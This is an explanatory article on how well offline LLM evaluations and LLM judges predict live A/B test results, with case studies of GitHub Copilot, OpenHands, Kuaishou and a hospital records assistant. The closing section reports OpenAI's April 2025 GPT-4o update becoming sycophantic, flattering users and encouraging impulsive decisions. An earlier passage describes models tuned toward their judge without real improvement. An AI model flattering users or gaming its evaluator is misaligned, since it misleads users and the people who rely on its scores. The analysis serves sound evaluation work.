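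Most teams have far fewer than 200 comparable launches. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Their evaluation practices ranged from informal "vibe checks" to more systematic methods. Some teams collected results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model.

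### How large a gain justifies skipping the A/B test

Once a team knows the relationship, it can calculate the risk that a change with a given score won't help users. In the support example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the share of solved problems by 0.05 points. Each further point of observed gain in score adds about 0.09 points to the expected outcome, and the actual outcome varies around this expectation with a standard deviation of 0.22. These figures give the following risks:

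| Gain in score (points) | Expected gain in solved problems (points) | Chance of no benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 2.0 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 4.0 | 0.38 | 4% |

A team that accepts a 10% risk can therefore ship a change without an A/B test only if its score rises by at least 2.94 points. It can drop a change without a test if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. About 14% of changes meet the first threshold and 6% meet the second, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

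The savings depend heavily on how strong the relationship is:

| True squared correlation | Gain needed at 10% risk | Changes that still need an A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 57% |

A team can also lower the limit from 2.94 to 2.36 points by halving the score's standard error, which takes about four times as many test tasks.

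These limits assume that effects follow a bell curve and that the team knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg instead estimated the relationship from simulated records, aiming for a risk of 5%. The resulting rule exceeded that risk for 20% of the records with 100 launches and 6% of those with 400.

Skipping A/B tests also removes the evidence needed to tell when the rule stops working. Schultzberg simulated a team whose changes begin to raise the score without improving the product, as can happen when developers tune a model towards its judge. The share of untested releases that didn't help users rose to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. The A/B tests that the team still ran on changes with middling scores revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Testing a random 40% of the releases that would otherwise have skipped A/B tests revealed it in 96%.

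### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 experiments from the public data of Upworthy, a media site that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it described what readers would get.

The squared correlation between the change in rating and the change in clicks was 0.023 after correction for noise. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the weak correlation. At a 10% risk, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so every headline went to an A/B test.

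However, the judge rated clarity while the experiments measured clicks, and a headline that hides an article's point may attract more of them. A judge told to predict clicks might have done much better. The experiments also didn't involve a product built on a language model, since people wrote the headlines. The result supports the method, which did not approve changes on weak evidence, but it is a poor guide to how well a suitable judge would predict outcomes.

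### GitHub Copilot

Studies of live products differ in what they measured offline and in what they compared it with:

| Product | Offline measure | Public or in-house | Live measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, code suggestions | Five tests of suggested edits | In-house, one adapted from the public HumanEval | Users' responses in A/B tests |
| OpenHands, a coding agent | Seven benchmarks | Public | Star ratings in A/B tests |
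| Kuaishou, shopping recommendations | A judge's scores for written strategies | In-house | Business results in A/B tests |
| An assistant for medical records | Predictions of which answers users would reject | In-house | Thumbs up or down, with no A/B test |

The Copilot study comes closest to the check that Schultzberg describes. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft project to build a single model to replace three that suggest code as a developer types. They compared five offline tests with the results of 20 A/B experiments, each comparing a candidate model with the version then in use. They analysed the project's two phases separately, so each correlation is based on at most ten experiments.

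None of the correlations they displayed was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

| Offline test | Live outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Adapted HumanEval, several lines | Accepted code still there after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
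| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

With ten experiments, a single correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant even before the adjustment, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship. The A/B results were also noisy, and the team stopped four other experiments early, mostly after clear regressions, so the worst candidates are missing. Both the noise and the missing candidates would tend to weaken the correlations.

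Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and give credit for suggestions that people had labelled as good. Candidates with higher scores tended to have many more suggestions dismissed but hardly any more accepted. Gong and colleagues think the tests partly measure how often a model makes suggestions. The Pseudo-Online Evaluation is the most promising measure because a better ratio was associated with fewer dismissals in both phases. However, the true correlation in the second phase could plausibly be anywhere from −0.92 to 0.34.

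In offline tests, the final model filled in 82.3% of the multi-line gaps in the adapted HumanEval, compared with 75.9% for the previous model, and did at least as well on Simulation Tests. In live use, however, developers dismissed 12.2% more suggestions than the control group and kept 11.6% less of the suggested code after five minutes. The control group used the previous model together with a separate code-completion model, so the offline and live results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the offline gains would have been a poor reason to launch the final model without an A/B test.

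Microsoft released the model only after also changing the editor software. With those changes, developers dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions than the control group, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. One change, which stopped the editor from showing suggestions the developer had already ignored, reduced dismissals by 22.4%. It left the model as it was, so an offline score for the model alone can't predict an effect like this.

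### A coding agent rated by its users

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) ran A/B tests on the coding agent OpenHands. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions with 15,000 users, who could rate the agent from one to five stars each time it finished a task. The agent used one of two models, chosen at random for each conversation.

Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% higher than GPT-5. The researchers sorted the sessions by type of task and compared the ratings with a public benchmark for each type. These are GPT-5's leads over Claude Sonnet 4, with negative numbers where Claude did better:

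| Task | Lead on the benchmark | Lead in user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Fixing automated build checks | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Fixing bugs | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | 15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research | 14.6% | −7.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |
| Writing programs from scratch | 19.0% | −17.9% |

GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven types of task. A company that chose the model with more benchmark wins would have switched to the one its users liked less. The biggest reversal was on writing programs from scratch, one of the two most common uses of the OpenHands agent. One possible reason is that the agent mostly gets a complete task and no further help in the benchmarks, while users sent a median of ten messages per session.

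Chen and colleagues also make an unreliable claim that the benchmark leads and the rating leads are negatively correlated. They give the correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of numbers in the table give about +0.30. They report a correlation of 0.66 for the two Claude models. With seven tasks, none of these values is clearly different from zero.

The individual leads are uncertain too, because some task types had as few as 35 ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars, a comparison with 35 ratings per model has a margin of error above ten percentage points, so the smaller leads could easily be noise. Users also rated only about 5% of sessions.

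In the same study, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 judged complete sessions. Their scores correlated with users' ratings at only 0.14 to 0.23, and they were harsher than users. Simple statistical models did slightly better, at 0.24 to 0.29, using features such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code to the project. An LLM judge therefore predicts one user's satisfaction poorly even when it reads the whole session, although averages over many sessions could be more useful.

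### Recommendations, customer support and medical records

The best result for a judge comes from a rather different product. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that writes strategies for recommending products on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. A strategy might change how the platform ranks items. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored the strategies, and the researchers compared these scores with A/B test results.

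The judge's overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results, and its correctness score had a correlation of 0.74. If one strategy improved the main business measure and another made it worse, the overall score would be higher 87% of the time for the strategy that improved it. Scores for other qualities were less predictive, down to 0.49 for feasibility.

Jiang and colleagues don't state how many strategies these correlations cover, so their precision is hard to judge. The successful strategies averaged 7.33 for correctness and the unsuccessful ones 3.33, so some of the failures may have had obvious flaws. Choosing between two sound strategies is probably harder. But noise in the A/B tests may hide a stronger relationship. One strategy raised sales by an estimated 1.1%, but the true effect could have been anything from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of 5.6%. Correlations of 0.67 and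 0.74 correspond to squared correlations of 0.45 and 0.55. In Schultzberg's support example, more than 80% of changes would still need an A/B test with a relationship of that strength.

The study is good evidence that an LLM judge can predict live results, but the judge assessed business plans, not chat answers. Schultzberg cites a closer match to ordinary chat products, a framework for customer support agents that Gupta and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026. The framework compares changes in an LLM judge's scores with business outcomes across versions a company has deployed.

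In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) examined an assistant built into an academic hospital's medical records system. Users gave a thumbs up or down to 878 of the queries in the final dataset, and a third of these ratings were negative. The researchers trained a simple model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer.

The measure of accuracy was the chance that a rejected answer had a higher predicted risk of rejection than an accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.72 using the query, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. It scored almost the same without the query. GPT-4.1 predicted rejection barely better than guessing, but it had to do so without seeing the answer, so its result is not a test of ordinary LLM judges.

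Rejection rates depended on who asked the question. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of question they asked, but physicians also complained about missing clinical details that a nurse practitioner may not have needed. A hospital's rejection rate could therefore rise because more physicians start using the assistant, even if the answers stay the same. The score on a benchmark with fixed prompts and a single judge wouldn't reflect this change. The study had no A/B test, and users rated only 1.6% of interactions, so it doesn't show whether a better offline score would have reduced rejections.

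### Judge errors that differ between versions

Judge errors do little harm to a comparison between two versions of a product if the error rates are the same for both. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If an update raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%, the judge's pass rate rises from 58.55% to 60.25%. The measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0, but it is in the right direction. If the errors shrink every gain by the same proportion, the scores predict outcomes as well as they would without the errors.

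The result changes if the judge is slightly worse at recognising good answers from the new version. Suppose it passes 87% of them instead of 90%, perhaps because the new version writes more briefly than the judge likes:

- old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%
- new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25 points, and testing on more prompts doesn't help.

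Small differences like this one are quite likely when a team replaces the model behind its product, since judges can favour particular styles and their own models' answers. A small prompt edit is less likely to cause them. The difference can also go the other way, and a judge that favours the new version's style could make a real loss look like a gain.

### Correcting a judged pass rate with human labels

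If people label a sample of the answers that the judge has graded, a team can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Let s be the share of good answers that the judge passes, f the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes, and q its overall pass rate. The true pass rate p is then:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers, and the labels show that it passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 76.5%.

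The correction is only as precise as the estimates of s and f. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for failure rates and adds this uncertainty to the result. By its method, if the error rates in the example come from 200 human labels, the corrected pass rate has a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The 200 labels alone, without the judge, would give a margin of 5.9 points. The 10,000 judged answers therefore narrow the margin only as much as about 110 extra human labels would. Judging more answers would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

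With a weaker judge, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the judge passes 75% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, the margin grows to about 12 points, and the team would do better to ignore the judge and use only its 200 labels. If the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, s − f is zero and the formula has no solution.

The correction also fails if the team labels answers from only one version. In the earlier example, applying the old version's error rates to both versions turns the apparent loss of 0.25 points into a loss of 0.29. With each version's own rates, the formula recovers the true values of 63% and 65%. But reliably detecting a gap as small as the one between 90% and 87% would take roughly 1,800 good answers from each version, or about 2,700 labelled answers per version including the bad ones.

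Chen and colleagues use a different method, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require separate error rates. It starts with the average human rating, then adds the model's average prediction for the unrated sessions minus its average for the rated ones. For example, if users gave the rated sessions an average of 4.0 stars, and the model predicts 3.6 for those sessions and 3.5 for the rest, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.5 − 3.6), or 3.9. The full formula reduces the adjustment when the predictions are poor.

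The researchers report that this narrowed their confidence intervals by almost 40% on average, which seems too much for the predictions they had. A model with a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings should narrow the intervals by only about 4%, and a 40% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.8. The model may have been trained on some of the same ratings, which would make its predictions look better than they were and the intervals too narrow. A team that uses this method can avoid this problem by keeping the ratings for training separate from those for the comparison.

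Both methods assume that the labelled answers resemble the rest. Users who rated OpenHands tended to send more messages than those who didn't, so even a well-calculated average may not apply to the majority who left no rating. Neither method can correct a mistake that the people supplying the labels also make.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test can miss a fault for a similar reason. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

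In early May, OpenAI published an account of its decision to release the update. Its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and A/B tests had suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the measured results were positive. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases specifically tracked sycophancy.

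OpenAI thought one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, because people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. An A/B test that relies on similar reactions is likely to reward the same fault. The offline scores and the A/B test agreed here, so a company could have a long record of accurate predictions and still approve an update like this one. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release evaluations and block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests looked good.
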